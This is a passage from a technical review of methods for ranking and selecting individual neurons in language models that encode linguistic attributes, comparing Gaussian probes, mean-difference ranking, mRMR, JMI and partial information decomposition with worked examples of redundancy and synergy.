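4. Try each remaining neuron in turn, and add the one that gives the highest log-likelihood on held-out words, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the probe assigns to the correct tenses. Repeat until the set has 50 neurons.

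If p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label, subtracting the average of −log₂ p from the entropy of the label Y gives a lower bound on the information the chosen neurons carry about Y. Each step therefore looks for the neuron B with the highest estimated I(Y;B|C), where C is the set chosen so far, whereas a univariate ranking uses I(Y;B).

On average, about 35 neurons captured most of the information the probe could extract from BERT, and adding more neurons increased it only slightly. Two neurons were enough to largely separate English past from present tense.

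### What the covariances add

The effect of the covariances is easiest to see when both labels are equally common and have the same covariance matrix. The probe's error is then Φ(−D/2), where D measures how far apart the two classes are relative to their noise. For two neurons with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, mean differences d₁ and d₂, and within-class correlation ρ,

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

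Suppose the search has already chosen a neuron with a mean difference of 2, which gives D² = 4 and an error of 15.9%. It now considers three candidates:

| Candidate | Mean difference | Correlation with the chosen neuron | D² of the pair | Error of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 2 | 0.99 | 4.02 | 15.8% |
| Weaker neuron with independent noise | 1 | 0 | 5 | 13.2% |
| Suppressor | 0 | 0.9 | 21.1 | 1.1% |

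The greedy search picks the suppressor, while a ranking by mean difference puts these candidates in the opposite order. But the search can add the suppressor only after choosing the neuron whose noise it cancels. At the first step no neurons have been chosen, so the search scores each neuron alone, as a univariate ranking does. If the best pair excludes the best single neuron, the search goes wrong at this first step.

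Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fit a separate covariance matrix for each label, which makes the probe a form of quadratic discriminant analysis, so its boundaries can be curved. Even with single neurons, the probe can use a neuron that has the same mean for each label if its variance differs between them.

Separate covariances also let the probe read an exclusive-or pair. Write "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and add a little noise. When the label is 0, A and B have the same sign and correlate at some positive value r. When it is 1, they have opposite signs and correlate at −r. Their means and variances are the same for both labels, and if the variance is s², Bayes' rule gives

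log-odds of label 1 = −2r·AB / (s²(1 − r²))

This is correctly positive whenever A and B have opposite signs. If both labels shared one covariance matrix, the two correlations would cancel, leaving the probe no signal to distinguish the labels.

The greedy search can still miss such a pair, since neither neuron alone raises the log-likelihood. It can find the pair only if it first selects one member for another reason, such as a weak signal of its own. Adding the other neuron then raises the log-likelihood at the next step.

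### Three rankings of the same neurons

Antverg and Belinkov compared this ranking with one based on the size of the weights in a linear probe trained on all neurons and one based on plain mean difference. They tested nine languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish), 13 attributes, and layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. Not every language marks every attribute, so this came to 156 configurations.

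The first comparison covered the top 100 of the 768 neurons in each ranking. Two random lists of 100 would share about 13 neurons on average, and three would share about 1.7. In every configuration, the three rankings shared more than that. The linear-weight and mean-difference rankings usually overlapped the most.

The rankings differed much more when Antverg and Belinkov compared languages. In layer 7, the mean-difference rankings for number in Spanish and number in French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons. The Gaussian rankings had almost no such overlaps, which Antverg and Belinkov suggest may be a weakness of that method. Redundancy could be a less damaging explanation. If Spanish and French use the same group of nearly identical neurons, mean difference lists the whole group for both languages, but the Gaussian method's greedy search takes one neuron from the group for each language,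 and small differences in the data can decide which one.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top k neurons. This is often the same kind of probe that produced the ranking, so a high score may come from the probe rather than the choice of neurons. To separate the two effects, Antverg and Belinkov tested a linear and a Gaussian probe with each of three rankings, the reverse of each ranking, and a random order.

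In about half the configurations, every ranking did better than random order and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as hoped. In many of the others, the Gaussian classifier did better on random neurons, or even on the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear classifier did on its own top neurons. In a third group, the Gaussian classifier failed because few informative neurons had normally distributed activations, and it was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

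Part of the Gaussian classifier's strength was memorization. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word type a random label, unrelated to grammar, and found that the Gaussian classifier learned these labels better than the linear one. Memorizing words especially helps with parts of speech, because many of the words are pronouns, determiners and other function words that keep recurring.

A fair comparison of the rankings requires using the same classifier for each. With small sets, the linear classifier was more accurate on neurons from the Gaussian ranking than on those from its own, but with larger sets its own ranking was better. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than both. The joint method therefore did best when the sets had little room for redundant neurons. Antverg and Belinkov say it lost its lead because a greedy search misses more of the good sets as the sets grow, and because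 the method passes over informative neurons whose activations are not normally distributed.

The same confusion affects other evidence about neurons that depend on each other. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) reports that decision trees, which can combine neurons, captured language skills better than majority votes, which treat each neuron as independent. But a tree is also a more flexible classifier than a vote, so some of its advantage may not come from which neurons it uses. Comparing selected neurons with random sets is a useful check. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), about ten neurons chosen by L1 regression from all layers were enough to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, but probes on random neurons also had some success.

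### Probes trained to read any subset

The Gaussian probe's fit gets worse as the set of neurons grows. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proposed a replacement that does not assume normal distributions. They train one linear classifier while repeatedly masking random sets of neurons, so that a single set of weights works tolerably for any subset. They then run the same greedy search.

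To compare the probes themselves, they gave them random subsets of neurons for 29 pairs of a language and an attribute. The table shows the estimated information as a share of the label's entropy:

| Neurons | Gaussian | Linear, trained on all neurons | Linear, trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| 50 | −1.20 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| 100 | −3.97 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| 500 | −413.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

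True mutual information cannot be negative. These negative estimates mean that the Gaussian probe was confidently wrong so often that its probabilities were less informative than the label frequencies alone, even though its accuracy tended to be higher than the new probe's. When a greedy search chose the neurons, the Gaussian probe did slightly better on the smallest sets but much worse on larger ones. Stańczak and her co-authors attribute its advantage on the smallest sets to its curved decision boundaries.

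Using the same weights for every subset reduces the information the probe extracts. On six attributes, a probe retrained for each subset of 50 neurons extracted 0.36 of the label's entropy, against 0.21 for the shared one. The loss should be especially large for suppressors, since a suppressor needs a large weight when its partner is present and a weight of zero when the partner is absent. A linear probe also cannot decode a label from an exclusive-or pair.

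Later studies used the new probe to test whether languages share neurons. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 43 languages and found that two languages shared, on average, about ten (20%) of their top 50 neurons for an attribute, compared with about three expected by chance. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) tracked this overlap during the training of BLOOM, a multilingual model. When two languages shared more neurons, a model fine-tuned on one did better on the other, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.72. Both studies may underestimate sharing if the search picks different copies of the same neuron in different languages.

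### Encoded and used information

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. They removed properties from the model's representations and observed its behaviour. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

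Antverg and Belinkov studied the question in individual neurons. They changed the top k neurons of each ranking partway through the model and looked at which word it then predicted. Setting neurons to zero had little effect. The model made more errors only after they zeroed about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, and no ranking clearly stood out.

Their second method shifts the neurons towards another value of the attribute. To turn a present-tense word into a past-tense one, it adds to each selected neuron a multiple of

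(average for past tense) − (average for present tense)

The multiple is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls towards zero further down the ranking. A shift succeeds if the model predicts the same word with a different value, such as "made" instead of "makes". "Prepared" would not count. The success rate rises with k and then levels off. These are the rates at that point for layer 2, with the number of neurons shifted in brackets:

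| Attribute | Linear weights | Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |

Across all layers and attributes tested in these three languages, mean difference had the highest success rate in 19 of 24 cases, and the Gaussian ranking in none. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, mean difference and linear weights were roughly level, and the Gaussian ranking was again behind. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that mean difference tends to select neurons that the model uses. It also selects neurons that serve other purposes. Shifting 50 of the neurons it selected for Spanish gender changed the predicted word 49% of the time, but only 37% of predictions changed in the intended way.

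The ranking with the highest joint informativeness did worst here, possibly because of redundancy. One copy of each signal is enough to read an attribute, but changing or deleting only one copy barely affects the later layers. Changing the output requires shifting the whole group of copies, and mean difference ranks those copies together.

The test also favours mean difference by moving each neuron in proportion to the gap between its averages. A suppressor has no such gap and would not move, so any place the Gaussian ranking gives to one is wasted here, even if the model relies on that neuron. Zeroing neurons avoids this bias, and no ranking clearly won that test. The results are therefore good evidence that mean difference suits this way of steering, but weaker evidence that the model makes more use of the neurons that mean difference picks.

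Recent models show a similar gap between encoding and use. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied how five Qwen and Gemma models copy a domain name or IP address out of a record in the prompt. Each "neuron" in their study is one coordinate of the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. They ranked the neurons by mutual information with the label, and separately by how much deleting each one weakened the correct answer. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models.

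Kadir and colleagues suggest redundancy as the explanation, since deleting a neuron does little harm if another neuron does the same job. On records from an independent source, detectors built from whole heads still worked well in all five models, while single-neuron detectors fell below chance in three.

### Judging rankings by agreement

If probe accuracy is a poor way to evaluate neuron rankings, one alternative is to compare the rankings with each other. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* after finding that a linear classifier for parts of speech reached 92% accuracy on 100 random BERT neurons, compared with 96% on the top 100 by mean difference. They assume that neurons found by several methods are more informative than others.

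Their first score, AvgOverlap, takes the top neurons from one method and from each of the others, divides the number that both lists contain by the number that either contains, and averages the results. NeuronVote instead combines the methods' rankings into one, with more points for higher places, and measures each method's overlap with that combined list. The averages for parts of speech in BERT, with lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, were:

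| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net weights | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 weights | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Overlap of high activations with the concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues call mean difference the most consistent method and say the Gaussian ranking needs further investigation. They note that its low score fits Antverg and Belinkov's finding about memorization. But memorization was a fault of the Gaussian classifier, and when Antverg and Belinkov held the classifier fixed, the Gaussian ranking was the best of their three for small sets of neurons. The method with the lowest agreement score is thus the only one in the table that explicitly chooses each neuron for what it adds to the others.

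Methods with the same blind spot will miss the same neurons. Mean difference and the overlap score both rate each neuron alone, so neither can find a suppressor. The penalized probes fit all neurons together and could find one, but a strong L1 penalty makes their rankings more like those from mean difference. When the penalty is strong enough, every weight is zero, and as it weakens, the first neuron to receive a weight is the one with the largest mean difference. Fan and colleagues set both the L1 and L2 penalties to 0.01, a thousand times the value Dalvi and colleagues had used in their elastic-net probe. Some of the agreement between these methods may therefore result from how they score neurons.

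Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and that a method that finds entirely different neurons would score badly, though they consider the second case more theoretical than practical. They hope that adding more varied methods will reduce the problem. They also acknowledge that none of the methods explicitly identifies neurons in superposition.

Using more methods helps only if they fail in different ways. Several methods for finding language-specific neurons rely on how often a neuron is active in each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead selects neurons by how little their activation distributions overlap between groups of languages. The frequency-based methods could all miss a neuron that fires equally often in French and Spanish but much more strongly in French, so their agreement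 would not be evidence that the neuron isn't language-specific.

Redundancy distorts the vote as well. Suppose four identical neurons carry each of five clues to a label. Two methods that each pick one neuron per clue, choosing at random among the copies, will share 1.25 of their five neurons on average, even though their lists contain the same information. Two methods that both begin with the four copies of the strongest clue will agree on their top four neurons, which carry only one clue. A better comparison would measure how much one list adds to a classifier that already has the other, which is nothing for the first pair of methods.

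## Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection, from gene data to neurons

The Gaussian probe scores a candidate neuron together with all the neurons already chosen, and the probe fits worse as that set grows. Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection (mRMR) avoids this by comparing only two variables at a time. It scores a candidate by its information about the label minus its average overlap with the neurons already chosen.

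### Thousands of genes, dozens of samples

Hanchuan Peng and colleagues developed mRMR in the early 2000s for gene expression data. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, but studies often had fewer than a hundred samples. *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) lists the sizes of five datasets from Peng's work. The colon cancer data had 2,000 features and 62 samples, the leukaemia data 7,070 and 72, and a set covering nine classes of cancer 9,712 and 60.

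Researchers usually ranked genes one at a time, by how much their activity differed between types of tissue, and kept the top ones. Because the activity of many genes rises and falls together, the lists were repetitive. Researchers had too little data to score whole sets of genes instead.

Peng and colleagues therefore corrected each gene's score using only its overlap with other single genes. With S for the set already chosen and n for the number of its members, the score of a candidate B is

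score(B) = I(B;Y) − (1/n) Σ I(A;B)

where the sum runs over every A in S. For neurons, the search works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's mutual information with the label and choose the neuron with the most.
2. Estimate the mutual information between each remaining neuron and the neuron just chosen, and add it to that candidate's running total.
3. Divide each total by n, subtract the result from the candidate's information about the label, and choose the neuron with the highest score.
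4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has k neurons.

The first choice depends only on the neurons' individual scores, as in the Gaussian probe's search. Choosing 50 of 768 neurons takes about 37,000 estimates, and ordinary greedy forward selection would have to train as many classifiers. But each estimate involves only two variables. If both are neurons sorted into four bins, they have 16 joint states, which requires just over 160 examples by Timme and Lapish's informal rule. The overlaps between neurons do not depend on the label, so a researcher studying many concepts on the same texts can reuse them.

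Peng and colleagues reported that minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance selection gave better predictions than simply taking the top-ranked genes on six gene expression datasets. They later tested the method with three classifiers on four datasets, including handwritten digits and heart arrhythmia. Gene datasets are too small to measure the improvement precisely. When Brown and colleagues compared nine selection criteria on five of Peng's datasets, the best and worst criteria for leukaemia differed by only three samples, and all nine performed about equally well on the colon data.

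The comparison is clearer on a larger dataset, Gisette, a digit recognition task with 5,000 features and 6,000 training examples. Brown and colleagues found an error rate of 4.2% with a univariate ranking by mutual information and 2.9% with mRMR, which also used fewer features (160 instead of 200).

### Choosing a partner for N1

In the earlier example of a feature present in 1% of inputs, mRMR finds the right pair by choosing N1 first and then scoring N2 above the copy N1′. The table adds two neurons. One is unrelated to the feature and to N1. The other, N3, fires on the feature, on half of N1's false alarms, and on an equal number of other inputs. All figures are in bits.

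| Candidate | Information about the feature | Overlap with N1 | mRMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Unrelated neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N3 | 0.042 | 0.102 | −0.060 |
| N1′ | 0.042 | 0.327 | −0.286 |

The unrelated neuron scores higher than the copy, which is harmless here because neither adds anything to N1. It also scores higher than N3, which is a mistake because reading N3 alongside N1 would halve the false alarms. Without N2, mRMR would choose the unrelated neuron.

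The mistake arises because the overlap term counts everything two neurons share, including information unrelated to the label. N1 and its copy share 0.327 bits, of which only 0.042 concern the feature. The problem is worse for rare features, because no neuron can carry more than 0.081 bits about a feature present in 1% of inputs, but the overlap between neurons has no such limit. Two normally distributed neurons that correlate at only 0.3 share 0.068 bits. The overlap term may therefore largely determine which neurons mRMR selects for a rare feature. A dataset with more positive examples would raise the limit on relevance, up to 1 bit when half the examples are positive.

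### Synergy and the overlap term

Suppose mRMR has already selected neuron A of an exclusive-or pair. Its partner B alone carries no information about the label and shares none with A, so B scores 0 − 0 = 0, the same as noise, even though adding it to A would supply the full bit of information about the label.

A suppressor neuron does even worse under mRMR. In the earlier example, where its noise has a correlation of 0.9 with a useful neuron's noise, it shares about 0.73 bits with that neuron and so scores −0.73. Yet adding it would reduce the error to 1.1%. A univariate ranking would treat the suppressor as noise, but mRMR ranks it below noise because it penalizes the shared variation that makes the suppressor useful.

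In *Feature Selection with Redundancy-complementariness Dispersion*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2015) explain that two features that depend on each other may be complementary rather than redundant. The size of their overlap alone does not show which is the case.

### Adding the overlap within each class

Brown and colleagues derived a general criterion that can distinguish them. They started from the goal of making the true labels as probable as possible given the selected features. How far a model falls short of this goal depends on how well the classifier uses those features, on what the unselected features would add, and on noise that no feature can remove. Selection affects the second part, and a greedy search reduces it most by adding the feature B with the highest I(Y;B|S) at each step. This equals

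I(B;Y) − I(B;S) + I(B;S|Y)

The last two terms are the earlier balance between synergy and redundancy, with the chosen set S in place of a single neuron. Overlap therefore helps when it is stronger within classes than overall.

The joint terms require too much data when S is large, so Brown and colleagues assume that the chosen features are independent of each other once B is known, and also once both B and the label are known. The joint terms then become sums over pairs. Giving each sum its own weight produces a general formula:

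score(B) = I(B;Y) − β Σ I(A;B) + γ Σ I(A;B|Y)

The derivation gives β = γ = 1, but over the previous two decades researchers had proposed criteria with many other weights. Brown and colleagues tested nine criteria, six of which fit the formula exactly. The last column below shows their average rank by accuracy. A rank of 1 would mean a criterion was the most accurate on every dataset.

| Criterion | β | γ | Average rank |
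|---|---|---|---|
| Joint mutual information (JMI) | 1/n | 1/n | 2.6 |
| mRMR | 1/n | 0 | 3.6 |
| Univariate mutual information | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Conditional infomax feature extraction (CIFE) | 1 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Mutual information feature selection (MIFS) | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Conditional redundancy only | 0 | 1 | 7.4 |

mRMR leaves out the last term, and so implicitly assumes that features are independent within each class. Peng and colleagues claimed that choosing by mRMR was equivalent to choosing by the full conditional mutual information, but Brown and colleagues show that it is not.

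Dividing by n also makes mRMR more like a univariate ranking as the set grows. Once the set contains N1 and seven neurons unrelated to it, the penalty for an exact copy of N1 falls from 0.327 to 0.041 bits. The copy's score is then slightly positive, and it again outranks an unrelated neuron.

JMI originally had a different form. It pairs the candidate with each chosen feature in turn and adds up the information that each pair carries about the label. This gives the same order as averaging I(Y;B|A) over the chosen features. When only one neuron has been chosen, the JMI score is therefore exactly what the candidate adds:

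| Candidate | Already chosen | mRMR score | Overlap within classes | JMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1′ | N1 | −0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| N3 | N1 | −0.060 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| N2 | N1 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| Exclusive-or partner | the other member | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suppressor | the useful neuron | −0.73 | 1.20 | 0.47 |

The new term moves N3, the exclusive-or partner and the suppressor above an unrelated neuron, which still scores zero. But, as in the Gaussian probe's search, the first member of an exclusive-or pair has to enter the set for some other reason. JMI also misses three-bit parity, because it evaluates neurons only in pairs.

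Averaging also weakens JMI's scores as the set grows. If only one of ten chosen neurons is the candidate's exclusive-or partner, the candidate's score falls from 1 bit to 0.1. Averaging also scores copies too high. With N1 and N2 both chosen, N1′, a copy of N1, adds nothing, but its average is 0.021 bits because it would be informative if only N2 had been chosen.

Conditional mutual information maximization (CMIM), which ranked fourth in the tests, uses the smallest I(Y;B|A) instead of the average. An exact copy of a selected neuron then scores zero however large the set becomes. But an exclusive-or partner also scores zero once the set contains a neuron unrelated to the pair, so CMIM protects against redundancy but can miss synergy.

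A sum over pairs is also sensitive to earlier selection mistakes. Chen and colleagues point out that once useless features have entered the set, a candidate's score can rise or fall because of its relation to them. They adjust the score according to how widely the pairwise terms vary, since a mix of strongly redundant and strongly complementary terms may indicate such mistakes. The adjusted method outperformed five established ones on their ten datasets.

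### The case for JMI

The average ranks come from 15 datasets with 13 to 256 features each. Brown and colleagues sorted continuous features into five bins, selected features with each criterion and classified examples by their three nearest neighbours. They repeated this on 50 random resamples of each dataset.

Scaling the overlap terms by 1/n mattered more than including the overlap within classes. Without the scaling, the sum of overlaps grows with the set while a candidate's relevance does not. Later choices then depend almost entirely on overlap, which explains the poor results for MIFS and CIFE. The criterion with β = 0 and γ = 1 came last. It also rewards copies, giving N1′ a score of 0.33 and N2 a score of 0.04 after N1 is selected.

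With only 15 datasets, many of the differences in rank may be due to chance. At the 99% confidence level, JMI was significantly better than only the two lowest-ranked criteria. The gap of 2.9 places between mRMR and MIFS was significant only at 90%, so the gap of 1.8 between mRMR and univariate ranking is weak evidence that mRMR is better.

Brown and colleagues also measured stability, meaning how similar the selected sets were across resamples. Univariate ranking was the most stable, followed by JMI. They recommend JMI because it offered the best balance of accuracy and stability, and suggest univariate ranking as a first step when data are extremely scarce. On Gisette, however, mRMR had a lower error than JMI (2.9% versus 3.5%).

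### Madelon

The Madelon dataset combines redundancy and synergy by design. It was one of five datasets in a 2003 competition, whose results Guyon, Gunn and colleagues describe in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*. They write that they built Madelon to illustrate the difficulty of selecting features "when no feature is informative by itself".

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MADELON* (2008), the dataset's examples form 32 clusters, one at each corner of a five-dimensional cube, and each corner has a random label of +1 or −1. The five coordinates are the original informative features. Another 15 features are linear combinations of those five, and the remaining 480 are random features unrelated to the label. A good method should select some of the 20 informative features and none of the 480 random ones.

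Brown and colleagues used each criterion to rank the features, chose the best number of them on validation data and measured the error on test data:

| Criterion | Features used | Random features among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMI | 16 | 0 | 9.5% |
| CIFE | 19 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Univariate mutual information | 11 | 0 | 10.8% |
| CMIM | 11 | 0 | 11.8% |
| mRMR | 17 | 14 | 35.8% |
| MIFS | 13 | 12 | 46.1% |

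Univariate ranking, which should have failed, came within 1.3 points of the best criterion, while mRMR selected mostly noise. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure of mRMR and MIFS to their lack of a term for overlap within classes. The example of N3 suggests how this happens. All 20 informative features derive from the same five coordinates, so many of them overlap strongly with the first one chosen. The random features don't overlap with it, so they score higher.

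Univariate ranking probably succeeded because single features usually carry some information even about random labels. Suppose 16 of the 32 corners are positive. Each coordinate divides the corners into two groups of 16, and the chance that both groups contain exactly eight positive corners is only about 28%. If one group has ten positive corners and the other has six, the coordinate carries about 0.05 bits about the label. With 2,000 training examples, that should be enough to distinguish it from the random features. Labelling the corners by parity would have removed these accidental signals, but it would also have left all of these criteria with no basis for their first choice.

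Madelon is therefore good evidence that penalizing overlap can be harmful, but only weak evidence of how well JMI finds synergy. This evidence also depends on using a classifier that can combine features nonlinearly. Brown and colleagues used nearest neighbours, and Guyon and colleagues report that all the best competitors on Madelon used nonlinear classifiers.

Univariate methods also did well in the wider competition, which attracted 78 research groups. Guyon and colleagues found that simple correlation with the label was very effective, although it left redundant features in the selected sets. For some datasets, the overall winners first reduced the number of features with univariate significance tests, then trained a neural network that could learn which of the remaining features mattered.

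### Sparse mRMR

Greedy mRMR has to fill all k places, even if every remaining candidate scores zero or less. In *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection*, Naylor, Poignard and colleagues (2025) replace the step-by-step search with a single optimization that can leave places empty. It gives each feature B a weight θ of zero or more and minimizes

−Σ θ(B) D(B,Y) + ½ ΣΣ θ(A) θ(B) D(A,B) + penalty

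where D measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. The first sum rewards relevance, the double sum charges for overlap, and the penalty pushes small weights to zero. Features with a weight of zero are dropped.

Naylor and colleagues use measures of dependence that do not require binning activations. A second stage applies the knockoff filter, which adds artificial copies of the features as controls and uses them to limit the expected share of false discoveries. The researcher therefore chooses a tolerable error rate instead of k. They report that the method performs about as well as HSIC-LASSO, an earlier method that also penalizes dependence between features, while selecting fewer features.

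This avoids one of mRMR's faults, since an unrelated neuron gets a weight of zero and cannot take the place of a useful one. It does not recover synergy. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, every feature B that keeps a positive weight must satisfy

D(B,Y) = Σ θ(A) D(A,B) + λ

The sum runs over all features, including B, and none of its terms can be negative, so D(B,Y) must be at least λ. A feature therefore has to pass a univariate threshold before its relations to other features can matter. Naylor and colleagues also consider two penalties that shrink large weights less. These lower the threshold, but D(B,Y) must still be positive because the sum includes B's dependence on itself. All three versions thus exclude exclusive-or partners and pure suppressors.

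### Pruning neurons and locating concepts

Huang, Song and Pao (2024), in *Large Language Model Pruning*, apply the idea of penalizing overlap to make language models smaller. They estimate the mutual information between neurons in a feed-forward layer, and when two neurons share a lot of information, they remove one without retraining the model. Their method uses no labels and so has no relevance term, although they cite mRMR as earlier work.

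In one pruning study, the choice of pruning criterion mattered in small models but not in large ones. The proposed explanation is that a large model has several neurons with similar roles, so removing any one of them has much the same effect. The result fits the other evidence of redundancy, but it does not show which neurons carry a particular concept.

There is very little evidence that mRMR can locate concepts in neurons. Its successes against univariate ranking come from genes, handwritten digits and similar data. Neither mRMR nor JMI was among the six methods that Gurnee and colleagues compared on Pythia, or among those that Fan and colleagues compared on BERT. Results from other fields may not carry over, because neurons in a layer may overlap in many ways unrelated to the concept, and the concept may be much rarer than a class of tumour.

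Adding both methods to the Pythia benchmark would be feasible. Ranking the 1,024 shortlisted neurons by mutual information took 32 seconds. If estimating an overlap takes about as long as estimating a relevance score, choosing eight neurons by mRMR would take about four minutes. JMI would take longer because it also needs the overlaps within each class. Its selections would also need testing with a nonlinear probe, since a linear one couldn't use any exclusive-or pairs that JMI finds.

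## Partial information decomposition as a guide to selection

mRMR and JMI approximate what a neuron adds to a set by combining scores for pairs. Partial information decomposition (PID) measures how much of the information in a single pair is redundant and how much is synergistic. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced it in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* because the older measure, I(Y;A,B) − I(Y;A) − I(Y;B), gives only the difference between synergy and redundancy.

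### The four parts

Williams and Beer divide the information that neurons A and B give about a label Y into four parts, none of them negative. Shared information is available from either neuron alone. Each neuron may also have unique information, which the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. The parts add up as follows:

I(Y;A) = shared + unique to A  
I(Y;B) = shared + unique to B  
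I(Y;A,B) = shared + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Subtracting the first line from the third gives what B adds once A is known:

I(Y;B|A) = unique to B + synergistic

A univariate ranking scores neuron B by its unique information plus the information it shares with neuron A. But once A has been selected, the value of adding B is B's unique information plus the synergistic information that the two provide only together. The ranking therefore wrongly includes the shared information and omits the synergistic information.

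*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) gives an example with three of the parts at once. The target consists of three independent random bits. One variable alone holds the first bit, and both variables hold the second. The third bit is encrypted with a random key, so that one variable holds the exclusive-or of the bit and the key, and the other holds the key. The pair has one unique, one shared and one synergistic bit. The single scores are 2 bits and 1 bit, which add up to the 3 bits in the pair. The balance is therefore zero, as it would be if the variables neither overlapped nor interacted.

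### Three equations for four unknowns

The probabilities determine the three quantities on the left of the equations, but there are four parts to find. Subtracting t bits from each unique part of any solution and adding t bits to both the shared and the synergistic part still satisfies all three equations. For N1 and N2, the neurons that both fire on a rare feature but have different false alarms, the shared part could be anything from 0.0004 to 0.039 bits. Defining any one of the four parts fixes the other three.

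Some pairs of neurons have the same decomposition under every definition that keeps all parts non-negative. If a neuron's score is zero, its shared and unique parts must be zero, so the exclusive-or pair has 1 bit of synergy and nothing else. If a neuron adds no information to its partner's, as with an exact copy, its unique and synergistic parts must be zero. These definitions can therefore disagree only about pairs in which both neurons have nonzero scores and each adds information to the other's.

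Williams and Beer define the shared part. For each value y of the label, they measure how much a neuron reveals about that value:

I(Y=y;A) = Σ p(a|y) log₂ [ p(y|a) / p(y) ]

They take the smaller of the two neurons' figures for each value and average over the values:

I_min = Σ p(y) · min[ I(Y=y;A), I(Y=y;B) ]

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from the unique part instead. Their definition has become known as the BROJA measure, after the initials of its five authors. They argue that if A has unique information, there must be some decision in which a person who sees only A can do better than a person who sees only B. Whether such a decision exists depends on how A relates to the label and how B relates to the label, but not on how A and B relate to each other. They therefore consider every joint distribution Q that preserves those two relationships,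 and take the one in which A adds least to B:

unique to A = min over Q of I_Q(Y;A|B)

The two definitions disagree sharply when the label identifies a combination of properties. Suppose texts are French or English and formal or informal, with all four combinations equally common, and the label identifies each text's combination. Neuron A is on for French text, and neuron B is on for formal text. Each neuron scores 1 bit, and the pair carries 2 bits about the label.

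| Measure | Shared | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BROJA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Either neuron alone raises the probability of the correct combination from a quarter to a half. This is 1 bit for every label value, so I_min counts 1 bit as shared, even though A gives the language and B gives the level of formality. I_min compares only the amounts of information, not what the information is about. The label determines both neurons here, so under BROJA Q can only be the true distribution, and A adds 1 bit to what B provides.

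The measures can also differ for yes-or-no labels. In the constructed examples, neuron C gives both false positives and false negatives, while neuron D gives only false negatives. The two neurons share 0.26 bits under I_min and 0.21 bits under BROJA.

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on the best one. Some of the properties that researchers have proposed for a good measure contradict each other, so no measure can have them all. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that the BROJA measure has no extension to three or more sources that fits Williams and Beer's scheme and keeps every part non-negative. Anyone who reports an amount of redundancy in a layer should therefore name the measure. The sum of a neuron's unique and synergistic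 parts doesn't depend on this choice, because it equals the conditional mutual information under any definition that satisfies the three equations.

### N1 and N2 decomposed

I_min and BROJA agree about N1 and N2, and about the other pairs below, which come from earlier examples. All figures are in bits.

| Pair (A and B) | Shared | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
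| N1 and its copy | 0.042 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.042 |
| N1 and N2 | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.039 | −0.0004 |
| Useful neuron (Y + N) and suppressor (N) | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 | +0.51 |
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

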